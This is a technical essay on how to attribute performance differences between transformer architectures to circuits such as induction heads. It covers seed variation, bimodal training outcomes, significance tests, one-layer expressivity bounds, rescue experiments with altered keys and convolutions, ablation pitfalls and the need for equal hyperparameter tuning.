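Heads within a layer have no fixed order, so head 3 in one model may do the work of head 7 in another. Bali and colleagues therefore matched heads by their attention patterns. For a head $h$ in a reference model $m$ and a head $h'$ in the same layer of another model $n$, they computed the cosine similarity of the two attention matrices on each of 100 prompts and took the average, $\bar{s}(h,h')$. They kept the best match in each of the other models and averaged over those models:

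$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m}\ \max_{h' \in n}\ \bar{s}(h,h')$$

Here $N$ is the number of models. A stability of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same attention pattern on these prompts.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability of heads was close to 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. In later layers, deleting the less stable heads tended to harm the model more, although the correlations were small and noisy. So a circuit found in the middle layers of one model may depend on heads that have no close equivalent in another run.

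The value of 0.70 is harder to interpret than it looks, because unrelated heads do not score zero. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far and another that always attends to the previous token. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{n}}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues report that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may simply come from the measure. The high score in the first layer could also have a less interesting explanation. Heads in early and late layers resembled one another more than heads in the middle did, so a good match was easier to find there.

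The measure records where a head attends but not what it copies. Two heads that attend to the same token and push its logit in opposite directions would count as a perfect match. The measure also doesn't require a one-to-one pairing, so several heads in the reference model can match the same head in another model.

Bali and colleagues also conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in two models, but measured the heads with cosine similarity. Because the scales differ, the higher value for the residual stream is only suggestive. A more stable residual stream would be consistent with different heads producing similar results, as in the bracket models.

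### Does depth make heads less reproducible?

Bali and colleagues conclude that deeper models diverge more from run to run. Their 12-layer models can add little support, because they differ from the others in much more than depth:

| | 2, 4 and 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per configuration | 50 | 5 |
| Training text | C4, 2 billion tokens | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens |
| Width | 512 | 768 |
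| Learning rate with Adam | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate with AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The comparison among 2, 4 and 8 layers is cleaner. Bali and colleagues kept the training settings constant so that any difference in stability would result directly from the architecture. But a learning rate of 0.0001 may suit the 2-layer model and be too high for the 8-layer one, which could make the deeper model's heads vary more between seeds. Bali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search over hyperparameters.

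Their own results with AdamW show that this is a real possibility. Adding weight decay clearly raised stability in the 8-layer models and in all the attention-only ones, at the same learning rate and depth. (For GPT-2 small, the learning rate also doubled, so that comparison does not isolate weight decay.) Perplexity hardly changed. A training choice can therefore change how reproducible the heads are without visibly affecting the loss, so tuning each depth for the lowest loss would not fully remove the confound.

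Bali and colleagues suspect that growing weights cause the instability, since weight decay limits that growth. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation across layers is negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The eight 2-layer configurations are uninformative because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. This evidence is correlational, and query weights may be larger in the middle layers for some other reason.

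Bali and colleagues measure how stable each layer is across seeds, and report that the gap between a model's most and least stable layers widens with depth. A 2-layer model has only a first and a last layer, and in the 8-layer model the middle layers were less stable than those at either end. The gap might therefore widen just because deeper models have middle layers, even if adding depth left the early and late layers as stable as before.

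The dip in stability in the 8-layer model, measured over 50 runs, is good evidence that middle-layer heads vary between seeds under this training recipe. Showing that depth causes the variation would require searching over learning rates and weight decay at each depth and measuring stability at every setting.

### Runs that either succeed or fail

On some tasks, almost no runs land near the mean, so a mean and a standard deviation describe seed variation poorly. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers and 250 of each size to count, then tested them on longer problems than those in training. At many sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one high and one low. The clusters also appeared in a continuous measure based on the loss, so requiring exactly correct answers did not create them.

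On the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but success became the most common result only in deeper models. A researcher who ran each depth once would probably place the threshold too high, and might claim that a depth can't support the behaviour even though some runs at that depth achieve it.

Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 models at each of several depths to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, but the two rules gave different answers on the test examples. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the word-order rule. If 7 in 10 six-layer models scored 100 per cent and the rest scored 0, their mean would also be 70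 per cent, and a comparison of means would show no effect of depth.

These clusters are hard to see in the ordinary training loss, whose distribution across 80 language models had a single smooth peak. A small spread in loss therefore does not imply that all the models learned the same thing.

For repetition, seeds cluster by whether the model has formed a circuit. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, could continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different training step for each seed. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten did at 160 and at 410 million parameters.

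The jump coincided with the appearance of previous-token and copying patterns in the attention heads, the two parts of an induction circuit. To test whether these patterns mattered, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before the jump and imposed the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after it. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, although they chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. A model that failed may have needed more than the 143,000 training steps it received. The experiment did not vary depth separately from width, so it cannot show whether extra layers make success more likely.

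### Comparing success rates

When runs either succeed or fail, the mean mixes two separate quantities. If a fraction $q$ of the runs succeed, with an average accuracy of $\mu_s$, and the others average $\mu_f$, then

$$\text{mean} = q\,\mu_s + (1-q)\,\mu_f$$

Suppose that successful runs of either architecture score 95 per cent and failed runs score 5 per cent. An architecture that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 has a mean of 32 per cent, and one that succeeds in 7 has a mean of 68 per cent. The second mean is about twice the first only because training succeeds more often. Successful models of both architectures perform equally well, and no individual model scores near either mean.

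Mean accuracy across all runs and mean accuracy across successful runs can move in opposite directions. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that as width increased, the first fell over a range of widths before rising again, while the second kept improving. The fall was entirely due to a lower success rate. They trained every width from 64 to 1,024 at a learning rate of 0.001, which may have lowered the success rate by being poorly suited to the wider models.

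Fisher's exact test can check whether 3 successes out of 10 and 7 out of 10 are really different. There are 10 successes among the 20 runs. If the architecture made no difference, every way of choosing which 10 runs succeed would be equally likely, so the probability that exactly $k$ of them belong to architecture A is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{10-k}}{\binom{20}{10}}$$

For $k = 3$ this is 14,400 out of 184,756, or 7.8 per cent. Adding the results that favour B even more ($k = 2$, 1 or 0) brings the total to 8.9 per cent. Including equally extreme results in favour of A doubles the total, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.18, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in nearly one experiment in five. With 2 successes against 8, the p-value would be 0.023.

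With a p-value of 0.18, the architectures could differ greatly or not at all. The 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 11 to 60 per cent for A and about 40 to 89 per cent for B.

Single runs are much less informative. If both architectures succeed half the time, an experiment with one run of each has a 50 per cent chance that one succeeds and the other fails, which would show the researcher a large difference that does not exist. If the true rates are 30 and 70 per cent, the better architecture wins in 49 per cent of such experiments, the two tie in 42 per cent, and the worse one wins in 9 per cent.

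When every seed fails, the number of seeds limits how high the success rate is likely to be. Ten failures out of ten are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer models give much stronger evidence. On the counting task, every seed at every width they tried failed the test on longer sequences, despite near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths. With 250 failures at a given size, a success rate above about 1.2 per cent is unlikely, at least for models trained at a learning rate of 0.001 for no more than 10,000 steps.

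## Linking an architecture difference to a named circuit

Suppose a researcher controls for all of these confounds by tuning her one-layer and two-layer models separately, matching their heads and parameters, training them for long enough and repeating every run. If the two-layer model still predicts repeated text better, the architecture explains the difference, but the induction circuit may not, because a second layer also makes many other computations possible.

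The usual evidence for the circuit comes from inside a single model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites three findings. Deleting induction heads harms in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text in the input to predict later text. The heads depend on earlier previous-token heads, and they appear just as in-context learning improves sharply. These findings show that the circuit does useful work in the model that has it. To credit the circuit with that model's lead over another architecture, the researcher needs a longer argument, and each of its premises faces an objection:

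| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The circuit explanation predicts this particular difference | The better model may be better at everything, or another mechanism may predict the same gap |
| The circuit appears in the models that perform well and not in the others | Something else may cause both the circuit and the performance |
| Disabling the circuit removes the advantage | Deletion may damage other computations, or spare heads may hide its effect |
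| Supplying the missing operation restores the performance | The operation may help in another way, for example by making training easier |
| Other explanations predict a different result in at least one test | Nobody can list every other explanation |

### What the one-layer bound rules out

The best theoretical support for the predicted difference is the theorem of Sanford and colleagues on one-layer transformers. If such a model has $h$ heads, an embedding dimension of $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, it can solve the induction task on every sequence of length $n$ only if

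$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

where $C$ is a constant. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the task into a game. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at position $i^*$. Because she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must contain at least $k$ bits of information. Together they write the sequence

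$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \dots e_k\, f_k\ ?$$

in which $e_i$ is a question mark at Bob's position and 0 everywhere else. The final question mark has occurred once before, just in front of $f_{i^*}$, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer model, each head's output is a weighted average over positions, and each position's contribution depends only on its own token and location. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing Bob's number and send him the total, which takes about $mp$ bits per head. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, she would win the game with a shorter message than the game requires.

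This argument fails for a two-layer model, because the first layer can copy each $e_i$ to the position of $f_i$. The contribution of $f_i$ then depends on Bob's number, and Alice can't compute it alone. So the proof and the circuit explanation both rely on the fact that, without an earlier layer, a key holds no information about the previous token. The theorem also holds whatever function processes the attention output, so a larger feed-forward part would not help a one-layer model.

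The bound is weak for the models that researchers train. The one-layer model of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads and a width of 768. With 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is 147,456, and even if $C$ were only 1, the theorem would rule out success only on sequences longer than about 295,000 tokens. If we count only the 64 dimensions each head would have with the width split evenly, the threshold falls to about 25,000 tokens, still three times the model's context of 8,192. The theorem therefore does not settle whether that model lacked induction heads because one layer cannot implement them or because training failed to produce them.

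Other proofs of this kind have similar conditions. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that existing approaches trade size, precision and depth against one another. These approaches do not show that a given number of heads must fail regardless of dimension and precision.

This type of bound also applies to tasks other than induction. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, the same type of argument shows that a small one-layer transformer cannot recognize Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. A one-layer model's failure would therefore be expected if the task depended on any of several circuits that pass information from one layer to the next.

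### What two layers can represent

In *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), Ekbote and colleagues prove that two layers with one head each are enough for a harder form of induction, in which the model finds earlier places where the last $k$ tokens occurred in the same order and predicts from what followed them. Ordinary induction is the case $k=1$. Their result holds for any $k$, while the best earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers.

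In this construction, the first head gives each position a summary of the $k$ tokens before it. The attention weights are proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, with the largest weight on the most distant token. For $k=2$ the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so "A B" and "B A" produce different summaries. The feed-forward part then computes a second summary, which drops the oldest token and adds the current one. The second head compares the current position's second summary with the first summary at every earlier position and attends where they match.

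*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an additional assumption, that an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer cannot represent this form of induction for $k \ge 4$. Adding a feed-forward part could solve the problem without a third layer, so a researcher who saw such a model fail might wrongly conclude that two layers are too few. Ekbote and colleagues also give a version in which a second head in the first layer computes the second summary, but it still has feed-forward parts and layer normalization between its layers.

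The construction needs a width of $6S+3$ for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens. For the 50,257-token vocabulary of some models above, that is 301,545, far wider than the models themselves. So the proof shows what two layers can represent, but trained language models with such vocabularies cannot be using this exact solution.

Ekbote and colleagues state that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach their construction. Their proof about training covers only $k=1$ in a much simplified model. Training first adjusts the first layer's position weights, then a single number that scales the second layer's attention, while every other part already has a suitable value. For the harder case of $k=3$, they trained a two-layer model whose attention patterns resembled the construction. This is encouraging, but it does not show how reliably training reaches the solution or whether it would at another learning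 rate.

### Mixing the previous token into the keys

If one-layer models fail because their keys lack the previous token, adding that information should help them. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to attention. Each head has one trainable number $\alpha$, which sets how much of each key comes from the current token and how much from the one before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

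The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha$ into a share between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A, the last token should attend to B. Suppose a key made entirely from A scores 10 and keys made from other tokens score 0. If the share is 0.5, the first A and the B after it both score 5, so the head attends to them equally. If the share is 0.1, A scores 1 and B scores 9, so B gets about 3,000 times as much attention as A, and a single head can do what the whole induction circuit does.

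Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models showed no such rise, but one-layer models with the altered keys did. Two-layer models with the altered keys showed the rise earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

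The change adds only 12 parameters to the one-layer model and no heads or layers, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement. The improvement is also some evidence against the earlier suggestion that induction heads merely accompany a general ability to combine layers, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

Olsson and colleagues trained each model once and used the same training settings for the altered and ordinary models. If those settings were poor for the altered one-layer model, they could only have hidden its improvement. Poor settings for the ordinary one-layer model would matter more, because the altered keys might only have made learning easier at that learning rate. The earlier rise in two-layer models is even weaker evidence, since the learning rate affects when a circuit forms. Settling this would require a separate search for good training settings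 for each version.

The altered keys also make other rules possible, such as attending to every word that follows a comma, so an improvement in overall loss could come from such a rule rather than from induction. Olsson and colleagues report that the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning shifted together, which supports their interpretation. They caution that in larger models this minimal mechanism may be only part of the explanation.

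### Adding a convolution to one attention layer

Okpekpe and Orvieto ran a similar test on MQAR, with more variants. They put a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, before the matrices that compute the queries, keys and values of a one-layer attention model, then tried it on each of the three alone. They also removed the convolution that Mamba already has:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
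|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on values only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on queries only | 2% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |

The failure with queries alone is evidence that a convolution does not help simply by making the model larger or smoothing its inputs, since this version has the same kind of extra parameters and the same mixing of neighbouring tokens as the others. The circuit explanation predicts the failure, because mixing the previous token into the query does not give the head information about which token came before B.

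The success with values alone is harder to explain. If the convolution mixes in only earlier tokens, the value at B's position contains both A and B, but the key there still contains no information about A, so the head can't use it to find that position. If the convolution also mixes in the next token, the value at A's position contains B. The head can then attend to the earlier A, which a single layer can do easily, and copy B from there. This would solve the task without an induction head in the usual sense, because the head would attend to A instead of the token after it. Its prefix-matching score would be near zero despite 99 per cent accuracy. A rescue test, which adds back the operation a circuit is said to lack, can therefore restore a behaviour without restoring the circuit.

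Adding an operation can change the best learning rate, so the original and rescued models each need their own learning-rate search. Okpekpe and Orvieto ran a search for each configuration, so a badly chosen shared rate is unlikely to explain the jump from 2 to 99 per cent. But the convolution may still have worked by making training easier, because the theorem does not rule out that the wider attention models had a solution that training never found. Local mixing in the right place supplied what the model needed in either case, but the result supports the claim that one layer *cannot* do the task only if no such solution existed.

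A convolution also helps language models in ways unrelated to induction. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) proves that one attention layer with a convolution can solve associative recall and copying. It also reports that the convolution improves perplexity and lets a model train without positional encoding. If adding a convolution improves a one-layer language model, some of the improvement may come from better information about word order. This explanation is less likely for the MQAR result, because the attention models there already received positional information.

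### A drop in the loss is not the circuit

Induction heads often form during a sudden drop in the loss, so researchers may take such a drop as a sign of the circuit. Okpekpe and Orvieto observed a sudden loss drop in a one-layer attention model of width 2,048, trained on sequences with 16 pairs, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that induction heads were beginning to form but that a single layer was not expressive enough to use them.

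In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models on short sequences containing two images, each followed by a randomly assigned label. The model then saw another image from one of the two classes and had to give its label. Random guessing among the five possible labels would score 20 per cent, but accuracy first settled at about 50 per cent because the models had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence before they could tell which one was correct. Induction heads formed later, and accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

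A one-layer model could take the same first step on MQAR. If it began by guessing among all 8,192 tokens and then learned to guess among the 16 values in the sequence, its loss would fall from $\ln 8192$, or about 9.0 nats, to $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 nats. Accuracy would rise only from almost zero to 6 per cent, which is easy to miss on a graph that runs from 0 to 100. Guessing among 16 values for 16 keys gives one correct answer on average, which would also explain why one-layer attention recalled about one pair per sequence at every length. The 2 per cent in the table above is close to one in 64, the accuracy the same guessing would give on the longest sequences.

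If this explanation is right, the model after the drop should spread its probability over the values in the sequence, with no preference for the correct one. A partly formed induction circuit should produce at least some preference for the correct value, or a head that attends to it.

The other one-layer models also show that the drop is a poor sign. Mamba solved the task and its loss dropped suddenly, while Hyena solved it with a smooth loss curve. In these one-layer models, a sudden drop was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the task. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained on ordinary text had no bump in the loss, so the same kind of architecture can show a sudden drop on one dataset and not on another.

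### Similar scores from different mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) intervened on the information passed between a model's layers to find out how it solves a recall task. (This is a different Arora from the one who led *Zoology*.) They trained two-layer models to recall one of 32 pairs, then replaced the relevant key in the sequence with another token, so that a model could no longer tell which value was correct. They then took the vector that an unaltered run had produced between the two layers at one position and inserted it into the altered run.

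If inserting the vector at the *value* restores the answer, the first layer must have stored the key's identity there, as in the induction circuit. If inserting it at the final query restores the answer, the first layer had already retrieved the value by itself. If only the vector at the original key works, the association must happen in the second layer. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for models of width 256:

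| Model | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention and Based used both layers, while Mamba and DeltaNet used only the first. The scores alone would not have shown this difference. A Mamba of width 32 used a third arrangement, with retrieval in its second layer, but this was a single trained model, and the circuit can vary between seeds.

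These measurements imply that only the models that use both layers should fail when they have just one. Arora and colleagues trained one-layer versions and found this pattern. Attention failed to learn the recall task, while Mamba scored 96 per cent with one layer and 91 per cent with two. A general benefit from extra depth would not explain why only some of the architectures needed it. The measurements and the depth results together are stronger evidence for attribution than the depth comparison alone, because the measurements identified in advance which models depended on a second layer.

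Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's layers and found that its short convolution performed the association step. Mamba could still learn the task with a convolution that covered two tokens, but it scored near zero with one that covered only the current token, so the convolution needed access to the previous token. In nine of the ten models that performed well enough to study, however, the convolution moved the key's identity to the next key instead of to the value. Arora and colleagues still call this induction because it has separate steps for association and retrieval. Under that broad definition, a model can perform induction without any attention head that resembles an induction head, so researchers who want to attribute a difference to "the induction circuit" have to define it before looking for it.

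Arora and colleagues' near-zero score for Mamba without a convolution conflicts with the 98 per cent that Okpekpe and Orvieto obtained. Both groups searched over learning rates, but Arora and colleagues trained on 1.6 million sequences, counting repeats, with one question in each. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained on 5 million sequences and asked about every pair, for a total of 20 to 320 million questions, depending on the sequence length. Batch size, weight decay and other details also differed. The convolution may be necessary only when training is short, but this would need a direct test.

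In a second task, Associative Treecall, the sequences follow a randomly generated grammar, and a variable number of tokens can separate a key from its value, so a short convolution cannot always span that distance. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution it usually relies on, scoring 93 per cent at width 256. This time, restoring the vector at the value recovered most of its performance, so the model had learned a two-layer mechanism like the one attention uses.

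Mamba trained without a convolution scored somewhat worse than the normal version, but slightly better than Based. The normal model used its convolution, while the model trained without one had time to learn a replacement, so a researcher who looked only at the scores could have wrongly concluded that the convolution played little part. Removing a component before training tests whether the architecture can learn the behaviour without it, whereas removing it afterwards tests whether the trained model uses it, and the two tests can have opposite results.

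### Disabling heads after training and during it

For small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues regard deleting attention heads after training as their best evidence. When they deleted induction heads, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning. They consider evidence from the same test only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, and they did not run the test on their largest models.

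Their in-context learning score is the difference between the losses at two token positions, so it can rise even when the model has become worse overall. Deleting most of the other heads raised the score, apparently because it made ordinary prediction worse and left more tokens for induction to improve. To interpret a deletion, a researcher needs the loss at each position as well as the difference.

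Deleting one head at a time can also miss a circuit completely, because each head looks unimportant if the others can do the task without it. Singh and colleagues studied models whose eight second-layer heads all showed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of them hardly changed accuracy, and even removing the strongest lowered it by only 1 or 2 percentage points. But when they turned off all the second-layer heads except the strongest, accuracy was about 98 per cent. The strongest head could do nearly the whole task alone, and so could the other seven together.

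The first layer also had spare heads: three attended to the previous token, and each alone could at least partly support one or more of the strongest induction heads. Disabling the circuit therefore means disabling every head that can do the same job. But deleting more heads makes it more likely that something else will be damaged, so a researcher also needs to delete the same number of heads outside the circuit and compare the results.

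Singh and colleagues also intervened during training. Their method, which they call clamping, holds chosen activations at fixed values while the rest of the network continues to learn. They trained the model again eight times, each time with only one second-layer head active from the start. Every version eventually reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but the sudden improvement came later than in the full model. So the extra heads made learning faster without being necessary for the task. A comparison that ended too early would therefore favour the model with more heads. (All eight runs began from the same initial weights, so the delays may differ for other seeds.)

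Singh and colleagues held different parts of the computation fixed and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction drives the formation of induction heads. One of them copies the chosen label to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on how the head finds the right token and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. If induction heads form late in one architecture, the cause might therefore be that the copying step is slow to learn, even if the previous-token step works well. Altering the keys would not fix that problem, so the failure of that intervention would not show that the circuit explanation was wrong.

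### Testing the other explanations

The evidence on induction is unusually good because several experiments had results that other explanations would not predict:

| Explanation of the two-layer lead | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More heads or parameters | A one-layer model should need many more of them to improve | It improved with the same 12 heads and 12 extra parameters |
| A general ability to combine layers | Altered keys should not help a one-layer model | One-layer models gained in-context learning |
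| Easier training through local mixing | A convolution on the queries should help | Accuracy stayed at 2 per cent |

The induction explanation is consistent with all three results, but the first two come from the same untuned experiment on ordinary text, and the third comes from a tuned experiment on a synthetic task. Local mixing might still make training easier on text, for example, even though applying it to the queries did not do so on MQAR. The results also don't rule out another mechanism that uses the previous token, such as the value-based solution described above.

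A more specific test is to look for the mistakes that the circuit should cause. An induction head predicts that a token will be followed by whatever came after it earlier in the text, which is sometimes wrong. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* as its induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

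A general improvement in language modelling would not make that prediction worse. Olsson and colleagues offer the example, which is only one passage, as an illustration, and it compares two moments in training instead of two architectures. By the same reasoning, if the induction circuit explains the two-layer model's lead over the one-layer model, the two-layer model should do better where a pattern repeats and worse where a familiar token has a new continuation.

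## Designing a comparison that supports attribution

A researcher can test most of the induction explanation in one experiment with four small models. The models have either one or two attention layers, and one model of each depth has a short convolution on its keys. She trains all four on a recall task, and again on a control task that does not require induction.

Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) can serve as the recall task. The control can keep the same sequence length, vocabulary and number of questions, but give each key the same value in every sequence and fill the earlier part of the sequence with unrelated tokens. The model then has to memorize the pairs in its weights, because looking back at earlier tokens doesn't help. The one-layer models get twice as many heads and twice the feed-forward width, so that all four models have almost the same number of parameters. The convolution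 acts only on the attention keys, because a convolution on the attention values could solve the recall task without an induction head.

### Stating the prediction as an interaction

The hand-built two-layer solution to MQAR in *Zoology* uses its first layer to place each key next to its value. A convolution over two tokens can do this instead. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that a single layer whose keys represent the previous token can solve MQAR, even with attention as simple as linear attention.

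A second layer should therefore help a great deal without the convolution and much less with it. It may still help a little, because the convolution frees the first layer for other work. On the control task, the second layer should make little difference either way. Statisticians call the difference between the two benefits an interaction. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the accuracies with one and two layers, and the superscript $c$ marks the models with the convolution, the interaction is

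$$I = (A_2 - A_1) - (A_2^c - A_1^c)$$

The invented accuracies below, in per cent, show one experiment that supports the prediction and one that does not:

| Experiment | Task | 1 layer | 2 layers | 1 layer, conv. | 2 layers, conv. | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Recall | 6 | 88 | 85 | 90 | 82 − 5 = 77 |
| Pass | Control | 70 | 72 | 71 | 73 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Fail | Recall | 40 | 80 | 48 | 86 | 40 − 38 = 2 |
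| Fail | Control | 50 | 75 | 52 | 76 | 25 − 24 = 1 |

In the failed experiment, the second layer helps on both tasks, and the convolution hardly changes how much it helps. Depth matters there, but the need for previous-token keys does not explain why.

A large interaction can also come from the 100 per cent limit on accuracy. Suppose that a one-layer model scores 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), and that a second layer and the convolution each multiply the odds of a correct answer by 81, whether or not the other is present. Either alone raises accuracy to 90 per cent, and both raise it to 99.9. The second layer therefore adds 80 points without the convolution but only 9.9 with it, an interaction of about 70 points, even though neither addition replaced the other.

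To guard against this, she can compare odds as well as accuracies. In the passing experiment, the second layer multiplies the odds by 115 without the convolution and by only 1.6 with it, so the prediction holds on both scales. Odds are uninformative when models make almost no errors, so the recall task has to be hard enough that even the best model makes some. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that two-layer attention solved all their versions of MQAR, so this experiment would need more pairs or a narrower model.

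An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference. It combines four averages instead of two, so it needs twice as many seeds for the same precision. If each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across seeds, 20 seeds per model give the interaction a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 8^2}{20}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

### Equal search effort

Each of the four models needs its own learning-rate search, and the searches have to be equally thorough. The best-known demonstration of why comes from work on recurrent language models. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a design from 1997, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and one found by automated search. On the Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, the published perplexities were 69.0 for an LSTM with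 28 million parameters and 65.4 for a recurrent highway network with 24 million.

Melis and colleagues then used the same automated tuner on every design to choose the learning rate, weight decay and several regularization settings. With 24 million parameters each, the LSTM reached 58.3 and the highway network 62.2, which reversed the ranking. The LSTM had improved by about 11 points and the highway network by only 3. Melis and colleagues suspect the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, and consider this nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

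Even with careful tuning, however, the better depth depended on the dataset. At 24 million parameters, a four-layer LSTM beat a one-layer LSTM by 1.2 points on the Penn Treebank but lost to it by 1.7 on Wikitext-2. Melis and colleagues regard a gap of 1.0 as statistically robust in their setup, so both differences are probably real, and a depth effect found on one dataset may not hold on another.

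Earlier papers claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) tested ten optimizers, tuning each one carefully, and found that the speedup over AdamW fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Unequal tuning effort can create a gap between models even when every setting is equally good. Suppose nine learning rates all give the same true accuracy, and the average of three seeds at each rate has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best of the nine averages will be about 6.9 points too high on average, because the expected maximum of nine normal draws is 1.49 standard deviations above the mean. The best of three averages will be about 3.9 points too high. Trying nine rates for one model and three for an equally accurate one would therefore produce a false gap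 of about 3 points on average.

### Setting up the sweep

For these small models, a researcher could try a grid of nine learning rates from 0.00004 to about 0.01, each double the last. If any model does best at the lowest or highest rate, she has to extend the grid until that model's best rate has a worse one on each side.

If a model fails at every learning rate, there is no best rate for the grid to enclose, so the grid should run from rates so low that the loss barely falls to rates so high that training diverges.

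*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes a more economical search. For each of four architectures, its authors trained models at 11 widths with eight learning rates, each about 1.8 times the last. They fitted a parabola to the final losses,

$$L = a(\ln\eta)^2 + b\ln\eta + c$$

and took its lowest point, $\eta^* = e^{-b/2a}$, as the best rate. When that point fell outside the grid, they used the best rate they had tried, although this is exactly when the grid needs extending. A parabola also suits a smooth loss better than a recall accuracy that jumps from near zero to near perfect.

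They saved compute by giving each trial only 5 per cent of the usual number of training tokens. Short trials are risky because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during training as the learning rate decays, as Wen and Hall found. The four recall models are small enough for every trial to run to the end.

She also has to decide in advance which measure she will use to pick the winner. In a language-model sweep in *ArchSpace* (2026), the recipe with the lowest validation loss, 2.488, scored 26.4 per cent on social-science questions, while another with a loss of 2.496 scored 30.0 per cent. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25 per cent, so some of this difference may be noise. Even so, if she chooses between loss and accuracy after seeing the results, she can pick whichever favours her explanation. Recall accuracy suits the recall task because it measures the behaviour she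 wants to explain.

The selection should use validation sequences that play no part in the final test. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) finds that tuning on the test data does less harm than textbooks suggest, since it raised accuracy only mildly and barely changed which model came out best. For a synthetic task, though, a program can generate as many new sequences as needed, so there is no benefit to reusing the test sequences for validation.

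### Fresh seeds for the final estimate

If a model did well in the sweep because of lucky initial weights, it will also do well on new test sequences. After choosing each model's learning rate, the researcher therefore has to retrain the model with new seeds and report only those runs.

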